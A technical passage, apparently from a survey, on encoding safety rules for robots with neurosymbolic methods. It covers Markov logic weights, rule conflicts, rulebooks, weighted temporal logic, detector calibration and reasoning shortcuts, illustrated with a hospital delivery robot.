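Here nᵢ(x) is the number of true ground instances of rule i in the data, and E[nᵢ] is the expected number under the model's current weights. The learner raises a rule's weight when the data contain more true instances than expected and lowers it when they contain fewer. Learning stops when the two numbers agree for every rule. Computing the expected number exactly requires summing over all possible worlds, so practical learners approximate it.

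Suppose a log records 100 encounters with people, none during an urgent delivery. The robot stayed still in 60 and squeezed past in 40. The learning algorithm treats the presence of people as fixed input and models only the robot's movement. With a weight of 0, the expected number of encounters in which the robot stays still is 50. This is 10 below the observed count, so the algorithm raises the weight. Learning stops at ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41, where the expected number is 60.

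This calculation does not account for harm, so the weight would be 0.41 whether all 40 squeezes were harmless or one of them broke a patient's hip. Counting the harmful encounter 100 times would lower the weight, because that encounter is a breach of the rule. The log would then contain 60 cases of compliance and 139 breaches, giving a learned weight of ln(60/139) ≈ −0.84, and the robot would prefer to move when somebody is near. Counting serious cases more heavily helps only if the data record what the robot should have done instead of what it did. *World2Rules* avoids this problem with its incident reports because the learner uses them as examples of danger.

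Learning also favours rules that help prediction. Khan and colleagues built a rule miner that keeps a candidate rule only if it makes held-out patient records more probable. In *Parallel Neurosymbolic Integration with Concordia*, Feldstein, Jurčius and Tsamoura (2023) added arbitrary formulas during training and found that the weights of the unhelpful ones dropped to zero. This is useful for prediction, because developers can add speculative rules and let training discard the unhelpful ones. But training could also discard a safety rule if it makes no difference in ordinary cases.

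Rare hazards are a further problem because a handful of cases can determine a rule's weight. For example, a rule might say that the robot must not move when oxygen tubing lies across its path, and the log might contain three such cases. If the robot stopped twice and rolled over the tubing once, the learned weight is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If it stopped all three times, raising the weight always makes the data more probable, so no finite value is best. If the log contains no tubing, the observed and expected numbers are equal at any weight, and the rule keeps its starting weight. Simulation can supply the missing cases, as it does for the driving system SafeAuto, but the learned weight then depends on how often the simulator produces a breach.

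For safety rules, it makes sense to learn only the probabilities from data and have people set the penalty for breaking a rule, keeping the two separate as in the ProbLog example.

### When the number of objects changes

Even carefully chosen weights can stop working when the robot gets busier. Suppose each package is a separate object, so that Urgent(p) ⇒ Move has one ground instance for every package p, with weight 1. One person is near, and the safety rule has weight 2. If the robot stays, it breaks one instance for each urgent package. If it moves, it breaks the single instance about the person. With k urgent packages,

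P(Move) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − k))

The probability of driving on is 0.27 with one package on board, 0.50 with two, 0.73 with three and above 0.999 with ten, although the rules and the danger to the person stay the same. A rule layer that picks the most probable world would wait with one package and drive on with three. Different rules can together outweigh a safety rule in the same way.

Poole, Buchman and colleagues derive the general form of this calculation, in which each weight is multiplied by the number of objects it applies to, in *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling* (2014). They also show that objects nobody has observed can change probabilities. With only the safety rule, the network gives Move a probability of 0.36 if the building has one person whose whereabouts are unknown and 0.003 if it has ten, even though the camera has detected no one. *Inference,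 Learning, and Population Size* (2018) explains that every additional object might be related to the ones in question, so its presence alone can affect a prediction.

Small differences in weight can also become decisive in large populations. In one of Poole and colleagues' examples, a single statement is linked to every member of a population. As the population grows, the statement's probability falls towards 0 if one weight in the model is 0.66, but rises towards 1 if that weight is 0.73. With only one individual, the two weights give almost the same probability.

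Jain, Kirchlechner and Beetz described this problem in 2007, calling the parameters of Markov logic models "highly domain-specific" and proposing to adjust them whenever someone applies a model to a new set of objects. In *Adaptive Markov Logic Networks* (2010), Jain, Barthels and Beetz explain why fixed weights fail. If every child has two parents among n adults, the chance that a particular adult is one of them is 2/n, which shrinks as n grows. They trained models on databases with 10, 100 and 200 children, then queried them about a group of two children and four adults. The correct probability for one child-parent pair was 0.83, but the models gave between 0.60 and 0.62, even with an explicit rule that each child has exactly two parents.

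Their solution makes each weight a function of the number of objects and learns the function from several databases of different sizes. A single database isn't enough, because many sets of weights can fit it equally well. Suppose the robot's log always shows three urgent packages. In an empty corridor, a weight of 1 per package then predicts the same behaviour as a weight of 2 per package combined with a weight of 3 on "not Move". On a day with one package, however, the robot moves with probability 0.73 under the first set of weights and 0.27 under the second.

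Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Size Aware Markov Logic Networks*, use a fixed formula instead. For each predicate in a rule, they count how many combinations of other objects it could connect to, then divide the rule's weight by the largest count. In Urgent(p) ⇒ Move, the statement Move connects to every package, so with N packages a weight of 1 becomes 1/N. On three benchmarks, this method clearly outperformed earlier ones when the number of objects differed between training and use.

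For the robot, however, dividing the weights solves the problem with packages but creates a worse one with people. In a building with ten people, the safety weight of 2 becomes 0.2 per person, so a single person in front of the robot has little effect on whether it moves. The table gives P(Move) for such a building when every package is urgent. In the last column, each rule has only one ground instance, as explained below.

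| Packages | People near | Fixed weights | Divided weights | One instance per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1 | above 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 10 | below 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The designers could raise the safety weight to 20 to make up for the division, but if they then moved the robot to a hospital with 100 people, each person would again count for only a tenth as much.

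Weitkämper (2025), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, explains when to divide a weight. A divided weight responds to the proportion of objects that meet a condition, while an ordinary weight responds to their number. In one example, a lake's pollution depends on the proportion of its tributaries that are polluted, but on the number of people who pollute it directly, so a good model would divide only the first weight. Division also suits a model trained on a random sample, since a sample roughly preserves proportions. The robot must not drive at even one person, whatever the number or proportion of people nearby.

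Dividing the weights doesn't always restore their influence, either. Weitkämper's counterexample is a rule of the form P ⇒ R(x). The robot's safety rule has this form, because "if a person is near, do not move" is equivalent to "if the robot moves, no person is near". When nobody has observed where people are, the probability that any given person is near approaches one half as the building fills up, whatever the weight and whether or not the designers divide it. Weitkämper prefers relational logistic regression, a related method in which influence runs only from conditions to conclusions. With this method, divided weights keep their effect in large populations, and an algorithm can compute the values that the probabilities approach.

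A simpler remedy is to rewrite the robot's rules. The order system can report a single predicate, "an urgent package is waiting", and the detectors can report "someone is near". Each rule then has one ground instance however many packages or people there are, which gives the constant 0.27 in the table's last column. Poole and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of ground instances that depend on a statement stays fixed, the statement's probability cannot drift to 0 or 1 as the population grows. The drawback is that the robot treats ten urgent packages like one. If the designers want a backlog to matter, they can add a rule for it with a weight too small to overcome the safety rule.

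Rewriting is harder for rules about relations between many objects. Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, considers rules such as "no robot may stand next to two others". With a fixed number of robots, designers can bring the probability that all of them obey the rule as close to 1 as they like by raising the weight. But at any fixed weight, that probability approaches 0 as the number of robots grows, because each breach carries the same penalty while the number of possible breaches increases. Koponen also notes that no known way of rescaling weights works in general. A large weight that looks as good as a hard rule in a trial with five robots may therefore permit breaches in a fleet of 500. If the designers cannot accept any breaches, they need to make the rule hard.

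## Deciding what happens when rules conflict

Hard rules work only if together they leave the robot at least one permitted action. Suppose a fire officer writes that a robot must leave the corridor when the alarm sounds, and a ward manager writes that it must stop where it is. These rules contradict each other outright, because every alarm in a corridor triggers both. The rules PersonNear ⇒ not Move and Urgent ⇒ Move conflict only when someone is near and the delivery is urgent. A safety rule can also conflict with a goal that nobody wrote as a rule. For example, a robot that must stay a metre away from everyone can't hand medicine to a nurse.

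Conflicts that depend on the situation are easy to miss. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents software that searches for sequences of events that make a set of rules impossible to obey. One of its examples is a robot that helps people dress. After the robot calls for support, it must open the curtains within 40 minutes. After a dressed user asks it to open the curtains, it must keep them closed for 30 minutes. If the request comes ten minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the robot cannot obey both rules. A tester who triggered both rules at once would miss this conflict, because the robot could wait 30 minutes and still meet the deadline.

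The same software can check whether rules prevent a goal from being met, but only if someone states the goal. In another example, the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. These rules are consistent, but they prevent the robot from staying with the user for half an hour. Across nine case studies, teams of lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others used the software on 233 rules and found 62 problems, including conflicts, redundant rules and gaps.

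### What each language does with a conflict

A Markov logic network weighs conflicting rules against each other, so a contradiction makes worlds less probable without ruling them all out. Richardson and Domingos needed this tolerance when four volunteers wrote 96 formulas about a university department, because no possible world satisfied the whole merged set. To test logic without weights, they had to use the worlds that satisfied the most ground instances.

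This tolerance works well for disagreements about facts. In an example from Lee and Wang, one source lists a bird called Jo as resident and another lists it as migratory, although no bird can be both. Jo is still a bird under every resolution of the conflict between these hard rules, so that conclusion has a probability of 1. When duties conflict, the possible resolutions often share no such conclusion, since the robot must either move or stay.

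Probabilistic soft logic can settle on a truth value between 0 and 1, which can hide a contradiction between rules. Suppose both robot rules are strict constraints. If a person is certainly near and the delivery is certainly urgent, Move must be both 0 and 1, so there is no solution. But if PersonNear and Urgent are both 0.5, Move = 0.5 satisfies both rules completely. A solution exists whenever PersonNear and Urgent add up to 1 or less, so the designers may see no conflict until the detectors become more confident.

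ProbLog combines the probabilities of facts, but it does not treat it as a contradiction when one rule requires an action that another forbids. Suppose a designer adds `required(move) :- urgent` to the earlier clause `forbidden(move) :- person_near`. If PersonNear has a probability of 0.8 and the delivery is urgent, the program returns 0.8 for `forbidden(move)` and 1 for `required(move)`. The designer can add `conflict :- forbidden(X), required(X)`, which gives `conflict` a probability of 0.8, but must still decide what the robot should do when the rules conflict.

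If the hard rules in a Markov logic network are inconsistent, no world satisfies all of them. The normalising constant Z is then 0, and the network defines no probabilities. A robot needs a default action for this case, such as braking to a stop, that doesn't depend on the rule layer's output.

### When small weights add up

Suppose PersonNear ⇒ not Move has weight 5 and six convenience rules have weight 1 each. The conveniences favour moving when a delivery is urgent, the battery is low, a lift is open, the robot is behind schedule, it is blocking a door, or another robot is waiting behind it. If only one of these applies, the robot moves towards a person with probability 1/(1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.02. If all six apply, the probability is

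e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵) ≈ 0.73

Tests that triggered one convenience at a time would have made the safety weight look adequate.

For a single yes-or-no choice, the designers can work out how large the weight has to be. Let w be the safety weight and S the total weight of the rules that favour moving. When all their conditions hold, moving scores e^S and staying scores e^w, so

P(breach) = 1 / (1 + e^(w − S))

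This is below a chosen limit δ when e^(w − S) is greater than (1 − δ)/δ. Taking logarithms gives

w > S + ln((1 − δ)/δ)

For S = 6 and δ = 0.001, the safety weight w must exceed 6 + 6.9 = 12.9. If the rule layer always picks the most probable world, w only has to exceed S. The extra margin matters if the layer samples its actions or passes the probability to another component.

The formula assumes one way to breach the rule and one way to comply. If the robot can choose among ten speeds that all break the safety rule and satisfy the six conveniences, ten worlds each score e^S, and the bound rises by ln 10 ≈ 2.3, to 15.2.

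The designers also have to recompute the bound whenever S changes. Adding a seventh convenience rule of weight 1 raises the breach probability from 0.001 to 0.0027, even if the safety rule is unchanged. New objects can raise it much more because of the domain-size effect. If the urgency rule has one ground instance per package, ten urgent packages raise S to 15 and the breach probability to 0.89. Retraining can also change S. A sensible precaution is to calculate S for the largest number of objects the robot could face, and to have the software reject any new rule that breaks the bound.

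Convenience rules can also outweigh a safety rule in PSL. With linear hinges, six convenience rules against a safety rule of weight 5 set Move to 1, which violates the safety rule completely. With squared hinges, Move is 6/11 ≈ 0.55.

In ProbLog, weak reasons can add up to a false alarm. Suppose a program has eight independent grounds for raising an alarm, such as a shadow or a faint sound, each with probability 0.1. The alarm is true if at least one of them is:

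1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

A robot that stops whenever this figure exceeds 0.5 would stop here, even though each fact is 90% likely to be false. Stopping is correct if the eight facts are separate hazards. If they are eight readings of the same shadow, ProbLog's independence assumption fails and the true probability could be as low as 0.1. Each new detector then makes the robot more likely to stop, and with 20 of them the computed probability reaches 0.88.

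PSL can have the opposite problem, where the grounds for an alarm don't accumulate. LINQS allows only "and" in a logical rule's conditions, so designers would write eight rules, one for each ground. If each ground has a value of 0.1, an alarm value of 0.1 satisfies all eight rules. An arithmetic rule that requires the alarm to be at least the sum of the grounds would give 0.8.

### Hard limits and tiers

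The simplest way to ensure that no number of convenience rules can outweigh a safety rule is to make safety rules hard and leave convenience rules soft.

Sometimes every option breaks a hard rule, as when someone steps out in front of a robot that can't stop in time. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) therefore doesn't class any situation as impossible. It describes the system used in nuTonomy's self-driving cars, in which each rule has a measure of how badly an outcome breaks it. For a rule against hitting people, this can be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes to reduce that energy.

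Such measurements make it possible to rank rules in *lexicographic* order, the way a dictionary orders words. The planner compares options on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle that it can't pass without leaving its lane. The planner first rejects a path that causes a collision. It then prefers a path that returns to the lane over one that gets slightly further but never returns.

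No finite weight reproduces this order in general. Suppose one path passes a person slightly closer than another but saves ten minutes. Strict priority rejects the closer path however small the difference in distance is, but with any finite weight, the ten minutes outweigh a small enough difference.

Weights can reproduce the priority order when violations take discrete values. For three true-or-false rules with one ground instance each, penalties of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because each is larger than all the lower ones combined. Halder and colleagues extend this to continuous measurements by rounding each violation to one of a limited number of levels, then packing the levels into a single binary number with the most important rule first. An ordinary optimiser can minimise that number, but violations of a rule that round to the same level count as ties.

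Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, accept an approximate order instead. Their driving controller has tiers for safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency, with penalty weights that differ by orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can still outweigh a safety breach. They also square the size of each violation, so very small breaches add almost no penalty, and compliance with the top-tier rules settled just below 100%. Similarly, in PSL with squared hinges, raising the robot's safety weight to 200 against an urgency weight of 1 lowers Move to 0.005, and no finite weight would lower it to 0. A linear penalty with a large enough weight would give exact compliance wherever that is possible, but Hajieghrary and colleagues chose squares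 because their solver was much more reliable with them.

### Rulebooks

People often agree that safety comes first but haven't settled the order of everything below it. Censi and colleagues define a *rulebook* as a set of rules with a *preorder*, a ranking in which two rules can be tied or left unordered. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If no rules are tied or unordered, this is the lexicographic method.

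Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks a car's path, and the car's rulebook ranks getting past the vehicle highest and taking a short route lowest. Keeping a safe distance and staying in lane rank between them, but neither has priority over the other. Under this rulebook, the planner rejects the blocked path and prefers the shorter of two paths that cross the lane line. The rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should cross the line or squeeze past inside its lane. Ranking one of the two middle rules above the other settles that question. Until someone ranks them, the planner's programmers make the choice, which is acceptable for lane position but much less so for two rules about injury.

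Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference a rulebook already expresses. Designers can add a missing priority, merge rules of equal rank (with a weighted sum, for instance), or add a new rule below all the others. Convenience rules added at the bottom can't override a safety rule, however many there are, so designers don't have to recompute a bound. Adding a rule anywhere else can overturn earlier decisions. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats weighted systems as rulebooks in which all rules have equal rank.

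The order of the rules can reflect a contentious judgment. In one test of planning software, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above avoiding other collisions, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed than in the first case.

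nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. That many rules form 19,900 pairs, so designers rank groups instead. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts its rules into groups such as safety-critical rules, precautionary measures and passenger comfort, and changes the order of whole groups to suit the driving context.

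Strict priority also has a practical flaw. If the top rule measures risk continuously, the planner will accept any violation of lower-ranked rules to reduce that risk slightly. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) addresses this by giving each rule a tolerated level of risk. Options below that level count as equally good under that rule, and lower-ranked rules decide between them.

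In the paper's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement. Avoiding a collision ranks first and staying in lane second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no order between them. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Option | Chance of a collision | Squared speed at impact | Average | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | none |
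| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 0 | staying in lane |

Slowing down gently has the highest average because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross. If the designers tolerate a 0.1% chance of a collision, keeping going is best. If they tolerate less, the car should brake hard or move over, depending on whether they accept a one-metre deviation from the lane. Slowing down gently is best under some measures that focus on the worst outcomes. People still have to make these choices, though the rulebook makes them explicit.

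### Exceptions

Designers can remove some conflicts by stating when a rule does not apply. The rules that Feng and colleagues check can include an "unless" clause, and the non-monotonic languages ProbLog and LP^MLN can also express such exceptions. For example, if the dressing robot must start within ten minutes of a request unless the curtains are open, promptness no longer conflicts with privacy.

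But an exception can leave a gap. With the curtains open, this rule requires nothing, so a robot could leave someone undressed indefinitely without breaking it. The designers need to specify what the robot should do instead, such as closing the curtains first. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing such rules, calls a set of rules insufficient if a system can obey them all and still do something undesirable.

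Exceptions work well for conflicts that people can foresee and describe. Halder and colleagues point out that listing every combination of conflicting requirements is often intractable, so a system with many rules also needs a general order of priority. An exception to a safety rule can also remove protection when it is needed, if a detector wrongly reports that the exception applies.

### Learning preferences while keeping safety fixed

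Weights can be harmless if they only choose between safe options. Signal temporal logic (STL) gives a path a positive number if it meets a requirement and a negative number if it doesn't. The size of the number shows by how much the path meets or misses the requirement. When a path must meet two requirements, its score is the smaller of the two numbers. Weighted STL multiplies each number by a positive weight before comparing them. Since a positive weight can't turn a negative number into a positive one, no choice of weights can rank a path that breaks either requirement above one that meets both.

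Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 1 metre from people and arrive on time. One path keeps it 1.3 metres away and gets it there two minutes early, so the margins are 0.3 and 2. Another keeps it only 0.9 metres away but gets it there nine minutes early, so the margins are −0.1 and 9. The first path has a positive score and the second a negative one, whatever the weights. A plain sum of the margins would favour the second path by 8.9 to 2.3.

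In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) learn rule weights from people's choices between paths. Earlier methods tried random weights or improved them gradually. Karagulle and colleagues take logarithms to turn products into sums, which lets a standard optimiser search for the weights that match the most choices. In a simulated navigation task with five pairs of paths, reversing one choice changed the robot's route.

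They also learned to rank Formula 1 drivers from three past races at Monza and tested the result on the 2025 race. Among drivers who started and finished, the method put 81.7% of pairs in the right order, against an average of 82.5% for random sampling. With all drivers included, it scored 85.3% against 78.8%. However, when the formula left out lap times, the score with all drivers fell to 64.7%, well below random sampling's 78.9%. These learning results are modest, but the safety guarantee comes from the mathematics and doesn't depend on them.

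The guarantee applies to the whole formula rather than to the safety requirement in particular, so the delivery robot could still pass too close to a person. Suppose a third path leaves 1.3 metres but arrives two minutes late. With equal weights, it scores −2, while the path that passes too close scores −0.1. If no path is both safe and punctual, the robot would therefore choose the unsafe one. Designers can avoid this by making the safety requirement a separate hard rule and using the weighted formula only to choose among paths that satisfy it.

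### Whether every breach should have a price

The best argument for trade-offs is that absolute priorities can stop a system from acting. If the rulebook in the pedestrian example tolerates no risk, the car brakes hard every time people walk along the pavement. A hospital robot under the same policy would hardly move, because someone could always step out of a doorway. Absolute priorities can also leave serious harms out of the decision. A strict rule about keeping clear of people could delay blood for a patient who is bleeding heavily in order to avoid a tiny chance of brushing against a visitor's sleeve. Both choices carry a risk of harm, so ranking the delivery as a convenience would be a mistake.

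The argument against finite weights is that no amount of convenience should justify some breaches. An open lift and a late timetable don't justify hitting someone, and neither would four more conveniences. With a finite weight, however, enough conveniences would together outweigh the rule against hitting someone. Often nobody has chosen that threshold, since it results from weights that different people set at different times. Halder and colleagues add that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios and that people easily misinterpret them. Censi and colleagues argue that the priorities for safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, not from engineers alone.

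Setting a tolerated risk also trades some safety for other goals, because a 0.1% limit accepts some collisions. But people can state the limit once, debate it and keep it fixed when somebody adds a rule about lifts. For the delivery robot, the top tier should therefore contain the risks of injuring people and of harming a patient by delaying treatment, and explicit estimates of harm should settle conflicts between them. Timetables, lifts and battery levels belong in a lower tier, where ordinary weights can do little damage. PL-Guard, the language-model guardrail, similarly gives safety priority.

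## Linking rules to what a neural network perceives

A rule takes effect only when the detectors report the situation it covers, however carefully it is ranked and weighted. Suppose PersonNear ⇒ not Move is a hard rule and the robot's detector misses 5% of the people in front of it. For each missed person, the rule layer receives "nobody near" and the rule permits any action. The robot can therefore move in up to 5% of the encounters the designers wrote the rule for, and its log will show no violations.

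Changing the weight can't fix this. With the earlier weights of 2 and 1 and an urgent delivery, a rule layer that samples its actions moves with probability 0.27 if its input includes the person and 0.73 if it doesn't. The overall probability of moving is 0.95 × 0.27 + 0.05 × 0.73 ≈ 0.29. Making the safety rule hard removes the first term but leaves the second, about 0.04. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the guarantees of shields, components that block unsafe actions, depend on assumptions about perception.

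Rules with several conditions are more vulnerable to detection errors. For example, "Do not hold a sharp object close to a person" needs one detector for holding and another for closeness. If each detects 95% of true cases and their errors are independent, the rule applies in only 90% of the cases it should. With five such conditions, this falls to 77%.

Misses in different frames often share a cause, as with the two sensors in the ProbLog example, so taking more pictures helps less than it seems to. Someone half hidden behind a trolley may stay hidden in every frame. Designers should therefore measure how many people the robot misses over a whole encounter, as well as per frame.

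### Calibration

A detector is *calibrated* if the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often those statements are true. For example, a fifth of the images where it gives PersonNear a value of 0.2 should contain a person.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose the robot passes 100 half-open doors with a person behind 20 of them, and nothing in the images shows which 20. A calibrated detector gives a 0.2 probability of a person every time, while an overconfident one gives 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.5, both output "nobody" every time and are right 80 times, so they are equally accurate.

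Under the rewards in the ProbLog example, moving is worthwhile only when the probability of a person is below about 0.11. With the calibrated detector, the robot waits at all 100 doors. With the overconfident detector, it drives past all of them and hits 18 people on average, given a 0.9 chance of contact each time it passes a person.

A confident mistake can also outweigh correct evidence from another sensor. Suppose a laser scanner gives a probability of 0.9 that someone is there, and the rule layer starts from even odds and treats the two sensors as independent. If the camera wrongly gives 0.3, the combined probability is still 0.79, but it falls to 0.16 if the camera gives 0.02.

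Developers can improve calibration by using labelled images kept out of training to adjust a network's scores, but this corrects only for situations that resemble those images. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, start from the observation that neural networks are prone to confident errors on inputs unlike their training data.

### Predicates that depend on each other

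Most neurosymbolic systems estimate one probability per predicate and multiply these to get the probability of a possible world. This assumes the predicates are independent given the image. The assumption saves a lot of computation, because a network with 20 predicates needs 20 outputs instead of about a million, one for each possible world.

The independence assumption fails when two predicates are linked and the image doesn't show which is true. Suppose a shape must be either a person or a coat stand, and the image doesn't settle which. The right belief gives 0.5 to "person only" and 0.5 to "coat stand only". Independent outputs of 0.5 each give those two worlds only 0.25 apiece, and the other half of the probability goes to "both" and "neither". If training penalises these impossible worlds, as semantic loss does, the network can avoid the penalty completely only by setting one output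 to 1 and the other to 0, which is a confident answer that the image doesn't support.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved this for constraints in general. Independent outputs satisfy a constraint with certainty only if they fix some predicates at 0 or 1, and those fixed values are enough to guarantee the constraint. The proof also showed that the best solutions are usually disconnected from one another, which makes training harder. The paper's main example was a traffic light that can't be red and green at once.

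Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that the bias came from leaving counterexamples out of the training data. They represented the two lights with handwritten digits, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labelled each pair only as permitted or forbidden. When the 3,200 training pairs included forbidden ones, two independent networks learned to classify the digits almost perfectly. Without the forbidden pairs, the networks classified both lights as off for every input. A single network with one output for each of the four combinations did worse than the independent networks because it assigned all the permitted pairs to the same combination.

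The reply works well for rules that people and robots can break, since developers can stage violations, such as a robot coming too close to somebody. It helps less with constraints on what can exist, such as the rule that nothing is both a person and a coat stand, because developers can't photograph a violation.

Designers can also avoid the problem by building the dependence into the model. Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice. Markov logic lets predicates depend on each other directly, and a DeepProbLog program can derive dependent predicates from a shared cause. For the ambiguous shape, one detector can have "person" and "coat stand" as mutually exclusive outputs, with probabilities that add up to 1.

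### When predicates swap meanings

A reasoning shortcut can give predicates the wrong meanings. Suppose the robot must stop if a person is near or a door is closed. The developers label each training image only "stop" or "go", and the network learns to treat people as closed doors and closed doors as people.

| In front of the robot | What the network reports | Result of the rule | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
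| Nothing | nothing | go | go |
| Person | closed door | stop | stop |
| Closed door | person | stop | stop |
| Both | both | stop | stop |

Every result is correct, and more images of these four situations would not reveal the mistake. The hospital then adds a rule that lets the robot push open a closed swing door when a delivery is urgent. The next time a person stands in the way of an urgent delivery, the network classifies the person as a closed door and the robot pushes forward. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a driving example of this reasoning shortcut, in which a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights is later used in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights.

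The swap is one of many possible shortcuts in the table. A "go" label allows only one reading, but each of the three "stop" situations could map to any of the three readings that produce "stop". An unrestricted network therefore has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every label right, only one of which gives both predicates their intended meanings.

According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues found in 2023 that the number of shortcuts a task allows depends on the rules, the combinations of predicates in the training data, the training objective and the mappings that the network can learn. In 2024 other researchers proved that, unless the rules are very restrictive, an unrestricted network can predict every label correctly while its predicates are arbitrarily bad. The benchmark suite rsbench, released the same year, includes tasks with known shortcuts,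 such as the driving task BDD-OIA, and a tool that estimates before training how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies whether a set of constraints allows any shortcut at all, and how much computation it takes to find out.

A network can satisfy a rule by never detecting its condition. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes this for rules of the form "if P then Q", which always hold if the network never detects P. If developers trained the robot's person detector only to satisfy PersonNear ⇒ not Move, it could do so by always classifying the corridor as empty.

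### Reducing shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the predicates themselves, at least in some images. This is expensive, and in the worst case, ruling out all shortcuts requires labels for every combination of predicates. The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) needs far fewer labels because it compares each input with a few labelled examples of each predicate. It learned predicates significantly better on several rsbench tasks, including BDD-OIA. But according to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, researchers have tried four kinds of remedy on BDD-OIA, including this one and full predicate labels, and none prevented all shortcuts.

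Training on several tasks helps if the tasks distinguish between the predicates. If the robot's images also have a label for whether it should say "excuse me", which it does only for people, four of the 27 mappings remain. The three shortcuts among them detect people correctly but misreport doors when a person is present. A badly chosen second task can leave the important confusion unresolved. For example, a label for whether the robot should sound a warning for any obstacle would add nothing to the "stop" label.

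When the data can't settle what a predicate means, the network should at least be uncertain. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) revisited the dispute about independence with this in mind. They pointed out that the digit test of Faronius and Dos Martires contains no shortcut for independent networks, because the only forbidden pair is two 1s, which reveals what a 1 looks like. They changed the label to whether the two digits differ, so that swapping 0 and 1 leaves every label the same. All 20 training runs predicted the labels almost perfectly, but 11 of them mistook 0s for 1s and 1s for 0s.

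For a pair labelled "different", the best prediction is a 0.5 probability for each order. Independent outputs can't represent this, because giving each digit a 0.5 chance of being a 1 also implies a 0.5 chance that the digits are the same. van Krieken and colleagues therefore trained a network with one output for each pair of digits and used a training objective that favoured spreading probability evenly over all the pairs that fit the label. It still predicted 99.7% of labels correctly. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 6.6%, compared with 55% for the independent network. With an ordinary training objective, the same network's calibration error was 45%, so dropping independence wasn't enough.

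An ensemble can provide similar uncertainty. If developers train ten copies of the robot's network and half of them swap people and doors, the average value of PersonNear in front of a person is about 0.5, and the robot waits. It also waits at every closed door, which is much better than driving into a person but makes the new rule about urgent deliveries useless until someone labels some doors.

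### Robot predicates learned from rule labels

NEUPRO, a robot-arm system by Ye and colleagues, uses the pretrained object detector Grounding DINO and learns its predicates from labels on whole rules. Its reasoner multiplies the values of a rule's conditions. If several objects could trigger the rule, the reasoner combines their scores with a smooth version of the maximum.

A rule might say that holding a sharp object close to a person is unsafe. If the network gives "holding" 0.9 and "close" 0.2, the score for "unsafe" is their product, 0.18. When the label is "unsafe", both conditions must be true, and training mostly raises "close" because the score is more sensitive to it. A "safe" label is less informative, since it means only that at least one condition is false. If the values are 0.9 and 0.8, training lowers both, even if only one is wrong.

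Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO on REASON, their own dataset of photographs of a real robot, with seven tasks such as detecting a likely collision or a sharp object pointing at someone. Accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% across the tasks. In another test, holding a hard object such as a cup above a laptop counted as unsafe, while holding a soft one such as a towel there counted as safe. NEUPRO classified every case correctly. The larger of the two vision-language models they compared it with flagged only 36% of the hard objects, even with the rules in its prompt. With 102 rules, the reasoner trained 9.1 times faster than a version based on dense tensors and used about a fourteenth of the memory.

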